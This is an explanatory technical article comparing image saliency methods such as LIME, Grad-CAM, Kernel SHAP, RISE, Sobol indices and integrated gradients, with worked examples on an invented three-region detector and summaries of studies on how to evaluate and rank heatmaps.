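# Comparing LIME, Grad-CAM and Other Saliency Methods on the Same Detector

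## What a head-to-head comparison of explanation methods consists of

Saliency methods are used to find which parts of an image drove a trained model's output. Each method takes the model and an image and returns a heatmap, an array with one importance value per pixel or region, which software usually displays as a colour overlay. Dozens of methods exist, and they often mark different regions for the same output. Gowrisankar and Thing (2023) show an example in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*. They gave a photograph of a real face to XceptionNet, a network trained to tell real faces from deepfakes (faces altered or generated with AI), and explained its output for that photograph with three methods. The Sobol heatmap is reddest around the left eye, the Grad-CAM heatmap is reddest at the nose, and LIME outlines a patch of hair.

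Explanation methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the features in the same order of importance, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. Researchers who want to know which method to trust have therefore run several on the same model and ranked the results.

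### Detectors, networks and heatmaps

A detector is a trained model that scores an image for the presence of something, such as a face forgery, a tumour or a dog. XceptionNet's score ranges from 0 (real) to 1 (fake). A model that sorts images into many classes outputs one score per class, and a heatmap explains one of those scores, usually the highest. The detector is a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number *f*(*x*), and the heatmap is an array φ(*f*, *x*), where φ is the explanation method. Changing the method, model or image can change the heatmap.

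XceptionNet is a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across its input. At every position, a filter produces one number, which is high where the input resembles its learned pattern. These numbers, laid out by position, form the filter's feature map. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and late ones to larger structures such as an eye, but the late feature maps are coarse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 7×7 or 14×14 cells as typical for a 224×224-pixel image, so one cell stands for a square 32 or 16 pixels wide. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from these late feature maps, which is why its heatmaps look like soft blobs.

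The main alternative to a convolutional network is the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then updates every list several times with information from the others. Learned attention weights determine how much information from one patch goes into another's list.

Many explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, use gradients. The gradient of the score consists of its rate of change with respect to each pixel *i*, written ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. Where that value is large, a slight change in the pixel would change the score noticeably. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals. LIME and Sobol don't need that access, because they alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. LIME alters superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels that a method treats as one unit. An algorithm named SLIC usually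 draws them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, uses superpixels because an explanation has to consist of pieces that a person can understand. Because LIME uses superpixels, its explanation in the face example is a patch with a hard outline.

### The parts of a comparison

Gowrisankar and Thing then ranked five methods, and their set-up has the parts that any such comparison needs. The model is fixed (XceptionNet with its published weights, though they repeated the exercise on a smaller network), and so are the images, which are ten frames from each of 140 test videos in a public deepfake collection. The set-up also has competing methods, each with its settings, and a score, which is the detector's accuracy on fake images after faint noise has altered the region that a method marked. The last part is a rule for turning scores into a ranking,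 and here the method with the largest fall in accuracy comes first.

A comparison also includes each method's settings, which are easy to overlook. Gowrisankar and Thing ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each image and took Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer, as is usual. RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, has no default number of masks, so they used 2,000 to limit computing time. They warn that other configurations can produce different results. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) supports this warning. It evaluated every method at several layers of the network and found that some apparent differences in performance effectively vanished once the comparison was fair.

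Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share underlying choices, such as what a "missing" region looks like. A comparison of LIME and Grad-CAM has trouble meeting this standard, because LIME removes parts of the image and Grad-CAM does not. A ranking of the two is best read as a ranking of two sets of choices, each under the settings the experimenters happened to use.

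The ranking rule matters more as studies grow. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested 17 methods with 20 different scores on several datasets, using both convolutional networks and transformers. The raw scores have no common unit, and some have no upper limit, so a plain average would let one badly behaved score decide the outcome. Their rule, "aggregate-then-rank", works as follows:

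1. For each score, take a method's median result on every pairing of model and dataset.
2. Average those medians and rank the methods on that score alone.
3. Average each method's ranks over all the scores that measure the same property, and report how widely the ranks spread.

Ranks are easy to compare, but they don't show how far apart the methods are. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a pass mark instead. In its test of whether the marked regions affect the score, a method passes only if it beats a heatmap of random noise by a margin whose 95% interval lies entirely above zero. Under such a rule, it is possible for no method to pass, a result that a ranking cannot show.

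### Why the model must stay the same

A strange-looking heatmap may be a wrong explanation of a sound model or an accurate explanation of a badly trained one. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) draws this distinction, and the two kinds of heatmap can look identical. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in medical images. If one team ran Grad-CAM on its own network and another ran LIME on a different one, nobody could tell whether a difference between the heatmaps came from the methods or from the networks. When every method is run on the same network, that network's flaws are common to all of them, and the remaining differences come from the methods, their settings and any random sampling they do.

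Kuturin and colleagues show how much the result of a comparison can depend on the network. They built a detector of AI-generated photographs for online marketplace reviews and tested the same seventeen kinds of heatmap on two versions of it. The versions used the same image encoder and differed mainly in how the team had compressed the training images. The team took photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region, blurred the parts that each heatmap marked, and measured how far the detector's score fell. With the earlier version, no heatmap showed an advantage over random noise. That version called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, so its score was nearly constant and there was little for any heatmap to explain. With the later version, twelve of the seventeen beat random noise.

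Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking depends on the detector, but judging by their data, it seems to depend on the test too. On the earlier version, filling the removed regions with an average colour instead of blur reversed the sign of the result for one family of methods. They did not repeat that check on the later version. A ranking from one detector is therefore weak evidence about another until someone reruns the comparison there.

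### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Explanation methods are hard to rank because there is no record of which pixels a detector relied on. Every pixel enters the computation, and an engineer can read out each intermediate number, but none of those numbers is the importance of a pixel. Importance also depends on a comparison. Measuring how much the nose mattered in detecting a face means asking what the score would have been without it, and someone has to decide whether to replace the nose with grey, blur it, or fill it in from another photograph. Different methods have different choices built in.

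In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) call it a mystery which input features contribute to a network's output. Domeniconi and colleagues (2026) describe the correct explanation of a real image as ill-defined, because it depends on what the particular network has learned, which nobody knows beforehand. A radiologist can outline a tumour, but the outline doesn't show what the network used. Gowrisankar and Thing argue that people cannot even draw such an outline for deepfakes, since they do not know which areas make a face count as real or fake. This is somewhat too strong for locally edited images, where a record of the edit may survive, but such records are imprecise. When Kuturin and colleagues checked theirs against the pixels, a median of 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the region that the editing tool had been asked to change.

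### What the studies score

Since no direct check is available, studies score heatmaps on properties that they can measure. Four matter for the comparisons.

- **Faithfulness** is the degree to which a heatmap marks what the model actually used. Most tests of it intervene on the image: they alter the marked regions and track the model's score.
- **Localisation** is the degree to which a heatmap falls on the region that people have annotated or planted as relevant. The simplest version, the pointing game, asks whether the hottest pixel lies inside that region.
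- **Stability** is the degree to which a heatmap stays the same when the input or the training run changes slightly.
- **Usefulness** is whether the heatmap helps a person do something, such as notice that a model is unreliable.

Authors use different terms. Klein and colleagues, for instance, call stability "robustness". Instead of usefulness, they measure a heatmap's "complexity", meaning how concise and understandable it is, and they compute this without human evaluators.

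Faithfulness and localisation are the two criteria readers most often confuse, and an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that a heatmap can be faithful but localise poorly. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies were against snow. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. It predicted "wolf" for a husky in snow, and LIME marked the snow. Judging by the classifier's behaviour on the other photographs, that heatmap is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues computed no localisation score, but the heatmap would have scored badly against a box drawn around the dog, because the marked pixels lie in the background.

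Localization scores do not establish whether a heatmap is faithful to the network. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI scans. The networks identified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, yet Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of those images. The networks may have relied on something else, since earlier work had found that cues outside the tumour predict its type in this dataset, or Grad-CAM may have put the heatmap in the wrong place. Akter and colleagues decline to choose between the two explanations. They also retrained the network with an extra objective that rewards consistent heatmaps. Across all tumour types, the share of images with the hottest pixel inside the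 tumour (the pointing-game score) rose from 27% to 36%, but of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one worsened and one did not change.

A heatmap can also localise well without being at all faithful to the detector. Kuturin and colleagues tested a heatmap that was just a bright blob in the middle of the picture, the same for every photograph and every detector. On one measure of overlap with the edited region it scored 0.462, against 0.466 for the best real method, because large edits tend to be near the centre. In the blurring test it did not reliably beat random noise. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) accordingly treats localisation accuracy as insufficient for judging a heatmap meant to explain a decision. The blob is also perfectly stable, so a high stability score is not evidence of faithfulness either.

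Testing whether explanations are useful requires human participants. In the wolf and husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course whether they trusted the classifier. Ten did after seeing ten of its predictions, and three did after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, and no group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. Still, the task had a right answer, unlike asking people whether a heatmap looks convincing. Domeniconi and colleagues describe an imaginary X-ray classifier whose tumour images all carry a small cross at the bottom. The classifier would learn to find the cross, and a user who expected to see the tumour marked would reject a heatmap that correctly pointed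 to the cross.

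## How the competing methods compute their heatmaps

Most of the methods in the comparisons are either perturbation methods or gradient methods. Perturbation methods, such as LIME and Sobol, need only the detector's scores for altered images, so they work even on a detector behind a company's web service. Gradient methods, such as Grad-CAM, need access to the network itself.

The differences are easy to compute for an invented detector that scores an image with three regions, A, B and C. The score is 0.1 when all three are hidden. It rises by 0.6 if A, B or both are visible, and by 0.2 if C is visible, so it is 0.9 when all three are visible. A and B could be the two eyes of a forged face, both carrying the same trace of forgery, and C could be a seam at the jaw. The methods produce different heatmaps for this detector even though its formula is fully known.

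### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square across the image and monitored the classifier's output at each position. In the usual form, the importance of region *i* is the fall in score when the square covers it:

φᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with region *i* hidden)

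The detector runs once for each position of the square. For their comparison in *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs on a 224×224 image.

On the three-region detector, occlusion gives A and B an importance of 0, because hiding either one leaves the other visible and the score stays at 0.9. C gets 0.2. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this weakness with a face. Covering only an eye or only the mouth may barely change the score, while covering both may change it a lot. The remedy is to hide several regions at once, but *M* regions can be hidden in 2ᴹ combinations, far too many to try. LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE and Sobol all sample from these combinations, but differ in how they sample and how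 they turn the scores into importance values.

**LIME** fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour near one image. The steps are:

1. Cut the image into *M* superpixels. LIME's own default algorithm for this is Quick-Shift, not SLIC, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019).
2. Draw random masks. A mask *z* is a list of *M* ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 hides it.
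3. Build the altered image for each mask, put replacement content where superpixels are hidden, and record the detector's score *f*(*z*).
4. Give each mask a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the altered image and the original. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as more of the image disappears.
5. Fit a linear model *g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φ_M *z*_M to the scores. The coefficient φᵢ is the importance of superpixel *i*.

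The fit minimises this objective over all linear models *g*:

Σ_z π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

The sum penalises errors more on masks close to the original than on distant ones. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any model with more than *K* non-zero coefficients, so that a person has only a few superpixels to examine (*K* was 10 in their image example). They approximate the solution by choosing *K* superpixels with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refitting their coefficients by least squares.

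Descriptions of LIME differ on what replaces a hidden superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues paint it grey, whereas Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LIME as filling it with an average of the neighbouring pixels. Two studies that both report using LIME may therefore have run different procedures. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation that applies whatever the filling. Hiding superpixels cannot reveal why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture.

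On the three-region detector, the width σ decides the ranking. If *D* is the straight-line distance between masks, *D*² is the number of hidden regions, and each hidden region multiplies a mask's weight by *w* = exp(−1/σ²). A fit over all eight possible masks, without the limit *K*, gives C a coefficient of 0.2 whatever *w* is. A adds 0.6 when B is hidden and nothing otherwise. Masks that hide B make up a share *w*/(1 + *w*) of the total weight, so A's coefficient is 0.6*w*/(1 + *w*), and B's is the same. When *w* = 1, all masks count equally, A and B get 0.3 each, and C ranks last. When *w* = 0.25, A and B get 0.12 each, and C ranks first. The order flips at *w* = 0.5. As *w* approaches zero, masks that hide more than one region stop affecting the fit, and the coefficients approach the occlusion values.

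**Kernel SHAP** replaces this adjustable weighting with one derived from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are regions and the winnings are the rise in score from the fully hidden image to the complete one. The value for region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [*f*(*S* and *i* visible) − *f*(only *S* visible)]

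where the sum runs over every set *S* of regions that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of regions in it. The formula is equivalent to a procedure that is easier to picture: uncover the regions one at a time in a random order, note how much the score rises when region *i* appears, and average over all orders. In the three-region detector, A comes before B in half the orders and then adds 0.6. In the other half it adds nothing. A and B therefore get 0.3 each, and C gets 0.2. The values add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

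Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that Shapley values are the only importance values of this additive kind with three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the values, plus the score of the fully hidden image, add up to the detector's score.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a region's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its value does not fall.

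They also showed that LIME's regression yields these values if the complexity penalty is dropped and the mask weights become

π(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [ (*M* choose *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ]

where *k* is the number of visible regions. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty image, which forces the fit to match both exactly. Otherwise it is largest for masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. With ten regions, a mask that hides one of them has a weight of 0.1, a mask that hides nine also has 0.1, and a mask that hides five has about 0.0014. LIME's weight, by contrast, only falls as more regions disappear. The change matters in practice. In their earlier paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, swapped one kernel for the other when explaining decision trees (models that reach a prediction through a series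 of yes-or-no splits). On one tree the sizes of the importance values changed, and on another some even switched between positive and negative.

The uniqueness proof applies only to a given rule for filling hidden regions. Kernel SHAP with grey filling and Kernel SHAP with blur can therefore produce different heatmaps, even though both satisfy the three properties. The exact calculation is impractical for a typical image because fifty superpixels have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of masks.

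**RISE** does without superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7×7 grid of random ones and zeros, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random number of pixels. They multiply the image by this soft mask, which dims some areas towards black. The importance of pixel *p* is the detector's average score over masks that leave the pixel visible, estimated from *N* masks *m*₁ to *m*_N as

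*S*(*p*) ≈ 1 / (*N* × E[*m*]) × Σⱼ *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*ⱼ) × *m*ⱼ(*p*)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[*m*] is the average mask value. The heatmap is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the score it produced. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for a deeper one, and report that sampling error sometimes leaves noise in the background.

If RISE keeps each region of the three-region detector with probability one half, A and B get 0.80 and C gets 0.75. A fourth region with no effect would get 0.65, the average score over all masks. A RISE value of 0.65 is therefore not evidence of importance, and only the differences between regions are informative. If RISE kept each region with probability above two thirds, C would rank first.

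**Sobol indices** come from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find out which inputs drive the output of a simulation. Fel and colleagues multiply the regions of an image by random numbers between 0 and 1, so that a region can be partly faded. The score then varies from copy to copy, and the method divides up its variance. The first-order index of region *i* is the share of the variance due to that region alone. The total index adds every interaction in which the region takes part:

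Total index of *i* = E[ Var(*f* when only *i* varies) ] / Var(*f*)

The expectation is taken over the settings of all the other regions. For the three-region detector, with each region equally likely to be fully visible or fully hidden, the total index is 0.58 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.13 for C. The first-order index of A is only 0.29, lower than its total index, so A's effect depends on another region. Fel and colleagues regard this separation of first-order and total effects as a main advantage of the method. Variance has no sign, however, so a region that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

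The standard estimate of these indices starts with two sets of *N* random masks. For each region, it copies the first set and swaps in that region's values from the second, which takes *N*(*M* + 2) runs for *M* regions. With 32 masks per set and an 8×8 grid of regions, that is 2,112 runs. Fel and colleagues need fewer runs because they spread the masks evenly over the possible values instead of drawing them independently. In their own tests, the method matched or outperformed its rivals with at most half as many runs.

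### Following derivatives back to the pixels

The plain gradient method builds its heatmap from the derivatives ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes it as a linear approximation in which the score *f* near the image *x* is roughly *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* is the gradient at *x*. The size of *w*ᵢ is the importance of pixel *i*. For a colour image, the software takes the average or the largest absolute value over the three colour channels. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

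A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. When a score is already near its maximum, a tiny change to any pixel may have almost no effect, so the gradient can be close to zero even where the network found strong evidence. A smoothed version of the three-region detector shows this. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the visibility of regions A, B and C on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be 0.1 + 0.6(*a* + *b* − *ab*) + 0.2*c*. This score matches the original detector's whenever each region is fully visible or fully hidden. The derivative with respect to *a* is 0.6(1 − *b*), which is zero when B is fully visible. With all three regions fully visible, the plain gradient is therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C, the same values that occlusion gives.

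**Integrated gradients** avoids this by collecting gradients along a path. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), start from a baseline image *x*′, usually black, and move in a straight line to the real image. Pixel *i* gets

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image brightens from black to its normal appearance. The integral averages the gradient over this range, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in value. Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the true value, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

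On the smoothed detector, the derivative for A along the path is 0.6(1 − α), which averages to 0.3. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as Shapley. Its values always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. The method resembles Shapley because its formula applies a cost-sharing rule named Aumann-Shapley, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out. According to the same paper, the method requires a gradient that exists and varies continuously, which common neural networks don't guarantee. If the invented detector used the larger of *a* and *b* instead of *a* + *b* − *ab*, the path would run along the line *a* = *b*, where the derivative doesn't exist, and software would have to choose a value for it by convention.

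The baseline is an assumption, like LIME's grey. With a black baseline, a black pixel has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and gets no importance, even if its blackness was the evidence. The path from baseline to image is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any other path also preserves the method's defining properties, except possibly symmetry, which requires equal treatment of interchangeable inputs.

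Many comparisons include two related methods. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

### Combining feature maps

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last. Let *F*ᵏ(*u*, *v*) be the value of feature map *k* at cell (*u*, *v*), and let *Z* be the number of cells in the map. The calculation runs as follows:

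1. Run the detector and store the feature maps.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradient over each map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*f*/∂*F*ᵏ(*u*, *v*).
4. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative results to zero: *L*(*u*, *v*) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ*F*ᵏ(*u*, *v*) ).
5. Enlarge the small heatmap *L* to the size of the image by interpolation.

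ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose one feature map responds to mouths and has weight 0.5, and another responds to hair and has weight −0.2. A cell where the mouth map has value 4 and the hair map has value 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. With the values swapped, the cell gets −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. Grad-CAM therefore shows only evidence for the score, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP can give a region a negative value.

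Grad-CAM extends an older method, CAM, which worked only on networks that average their feature maps immediately before the classification layer. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks more generally and requires one forward pass and one partial backward pass. Step 5 adds no information, because a 7×7 heatmap contains 49 values regardless of the picture's size.

**Grad-CAM++** changes step 3. A plain average favours feature maps that respond over a large area, and a feature that occurs in one small spot, or in several separate objects, can end up with too little weight. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and gives each cell its own coefficient. With *g* for the gradient at a cell and Σ*F*ᵏ for the sum of the whole map, the weight of map *k* in the usual implementation is

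αₖ = Σ [ *g*² / (2*g*² + *g*³ Σ*F*ᵏ) ] × ReLU(*g*)

where the outer sum runs over the cells. The formula comes from second and third derivatives, but for an exponential of the score these reduce to powers of *g*, so no extra backward pass is necessary. The remaining steps match Grad-CAM.

### Relevance propagation, XRAI and attention maps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also goes backward through the network, but it passes shares of the score instead of derivatives. It starts with the whole score at the output. Each unit then divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed (the feeding unit's activation times the connecting weight). Repeating this layer by layer carries the score back to the pixels. The dividing rule has several variants, and different layers may use different ones. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT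 with every unit's reference activation set to zero. LRP therefore also has a built-in representation of absence, although it is never shown as an altered image.

XRAI combines pixel importance scores into regions. It runs integrated gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one and adds the results, which lessens the problem with dark pixels. It then divides the image into overlapping segments at several scales and selects them one by one, starting with those that have the most importance for their area. The heatmap shows the order in which the segments were selected.

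Researchers can read attention weights directly from a vision transformer. One common method, attention rollout, averages the weights within each layer, adds a term for the information that each patch keeps from itself, and multiplies the results across layers. The product estimates how much information from each image patch reached the position from which the network computes its output. Rollout needs a single forward pass and no gradients. It produces the same heatmap for every class, because the attention weights don't depend on which class score the user wants to explain. Other attention methods produce class-specific heatmaps by weighting the attention with gradients.

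### What access and how many runs

The table lists what each method needs for a single heatmap. A gradient step consists of one forward run and one backward pass.

| Method | Access | Cost of one heatmap | Smallest unit marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Score only | One run per position (441 in Petsiuk and colleagues' set-up) | Position of the square |
| LIME | Score only | About 1,000 runs | Superpixel |
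| Kernel SHAP | Score only | 2ᴹ runs if exact, otherwise a sample | Superpixel |
| RISE | Score only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | Pixel, heavily smoothed |
| Sobol | Score only | *N*(*M* + 2) runs | Grid cell |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 gradient step | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient steps | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Feature maps and gradients at one layer | 1 gradient step | Feature-map cell |
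| LRP | All weights and activations | 1 run and 1 backward sweep | Pixel |
| XRAI | Gradients | Two sets of integrated gradients | Segment |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 1 run | Patch |

The LIME figure is the setting Petsiuk and colleagues took from LIME's code. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time. The difference in computing time between methods affects comparisons, since researchers tend to cut the number of runs for the slow methods but not for the fast ones.

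### Eight answers about one detector

The next table lists the values for the invented three-region detector. It leaves out Grad-CAM, LRP and attention rollout because this detector has no layers.

| Method | A | B | C | Ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | C |
| Plain gradient (smoothed detector) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | C |
| LIME-style fit, *w* = 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | C |
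| LIME-style fit, *w* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A and B |
| Kernel SHAP (exact) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A and B |
| Integrated gradients (smoothed detector) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A and B |
| RISE, half the regions kept | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | A and B |
| Sobol, total index | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.13 | A and B |

Every row is correct by its own definition. Occlusion measures how much hiding one region alone lowers the score, and hiding one eye does not lower it. Kernel SHAP assigns each region a fair share of the total rise in score, and the eyes together account for most of that rise. C is the place to look for a single retouch that would lower the score, while A and B are where to look for the evidence of forgery. The methods also disagree within each of the two families, since the plain gradient agrees with occlusion and integrated gradients agrees with Kernel SHAP.

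In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalise this observation. They show that eight methods each find the linear model *g* that best imitates the detector *f* in some neighbourhood of the image *x*. The neighbourhood is a rule for producing altered copies of *x*. Each method minimises the expected value of a loss ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*, ξ), where ξ is the random alteration. The loss measures either the squared difference between the scores of *f* and *g* or the difference between their gradients.

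The eight methods alter the image in one of three ways. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the pixels, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks to zero. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, uses the same noise with the squared loss. Integrated gradients fades the whole image towards black by a random amount, and Gradient × Input is its limit as the fading shrinks to zero. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features off entirely, and differ in how often they switch off a given number of features.

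The kinds of alteration give different answers even for a detector whose score is just a weighted sum of pixel values. Adding noise recovers the weight *w*ᵢ of each pixel, while fading and switching off recover *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the weight times the pixel's value. For a dark pixel with weight 3 and value 0.1 and a bright pixel with weight 1 and value 0.9, the plain gradient ranks the dark pixel first (3 against 1), while integrated gradients ranks the bright one first (0.9 against 0.3). Han and colleagues treat recovery of the true weights as a test of quality, so they recommend SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the plain gradient for continuous data such as pixel values. That recommendation is open to dispute, because a user who asks what produced a particular score may well want each pixel's contribution *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, which the weight alone doesn't give.

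Their main theorem is that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any linear approximation of *f* can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least *d*. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's error is largest and build a neighbourhood that stretches from the original image to that input. If *f* is linear, *d* is zero and the bound is trivial, but for a deep network *d* may be large.

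The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good on realistic images, because the bad neighbourhood may consist of images that look like static and that no user cares about. Han and colleagues say that once somebody has specified the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one fitted to it. Their experiments bear more directly on rankings. Using a small neural network trained on national health statistics, they altered the features that each method had marked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best, but when they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A test that removes regions therefore favours methods built on removal. All of these experiments used tables of numbers rather than images.

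Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LRP fall outside the framework, so it is of limited use for comparing LIME with Grad-CAM. Han and colleagues exclude LRP because two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP heatmaps if their internal structure differs. They exclude the two CAM methods as "model-independent". Taken literally, this label is too strong, since feature maps and gradients come from the model. Their argument concerns classifiers that convert raw class scores into probabilities by comparing the scores with each other. Adding the same quantity to every raw score can change the gradients, and therefore the heatmap, without changing the probabilities.

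### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how large such differences are on real data in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought that the raw importance values of different methods were not comparable. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they gave different top features, ranked those features differently, or gave them different signs.

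Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the *k* most important features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by checking whether they order each pair the same way.

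They then applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) to tables, news text and photographs. On the tables, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues later derived the same division from the type of alteration. On news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words.

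Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on 1,449 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, but essentially zero (0.001) between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The median below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey report from this study therefore covers pairs of methods with very different levels of agreement.

The high figure calls for caution because Krishna and colleagues used hand-annotated object outlines as superpixels instead of generating them with an algorithm. These outlines probably gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only a few large regions to rank, and using more than 50 altered copies per image hardly changed the explanations. The low figure comes from ranking every pixel, where small fluctuations can reorder thousands of nearly equal values. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely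 the method divides the image. They did not compare LIME with any gradient method on photographs, and Grad-CAM was not among the six methods.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reduces disagreement between explanation methods by making their agreement part of the model's training objective, with an adjustable weight. This may suit a developer who is free to choose the model, but it can't show which heatmap was right for an existing detector, because retraining produces a different model.

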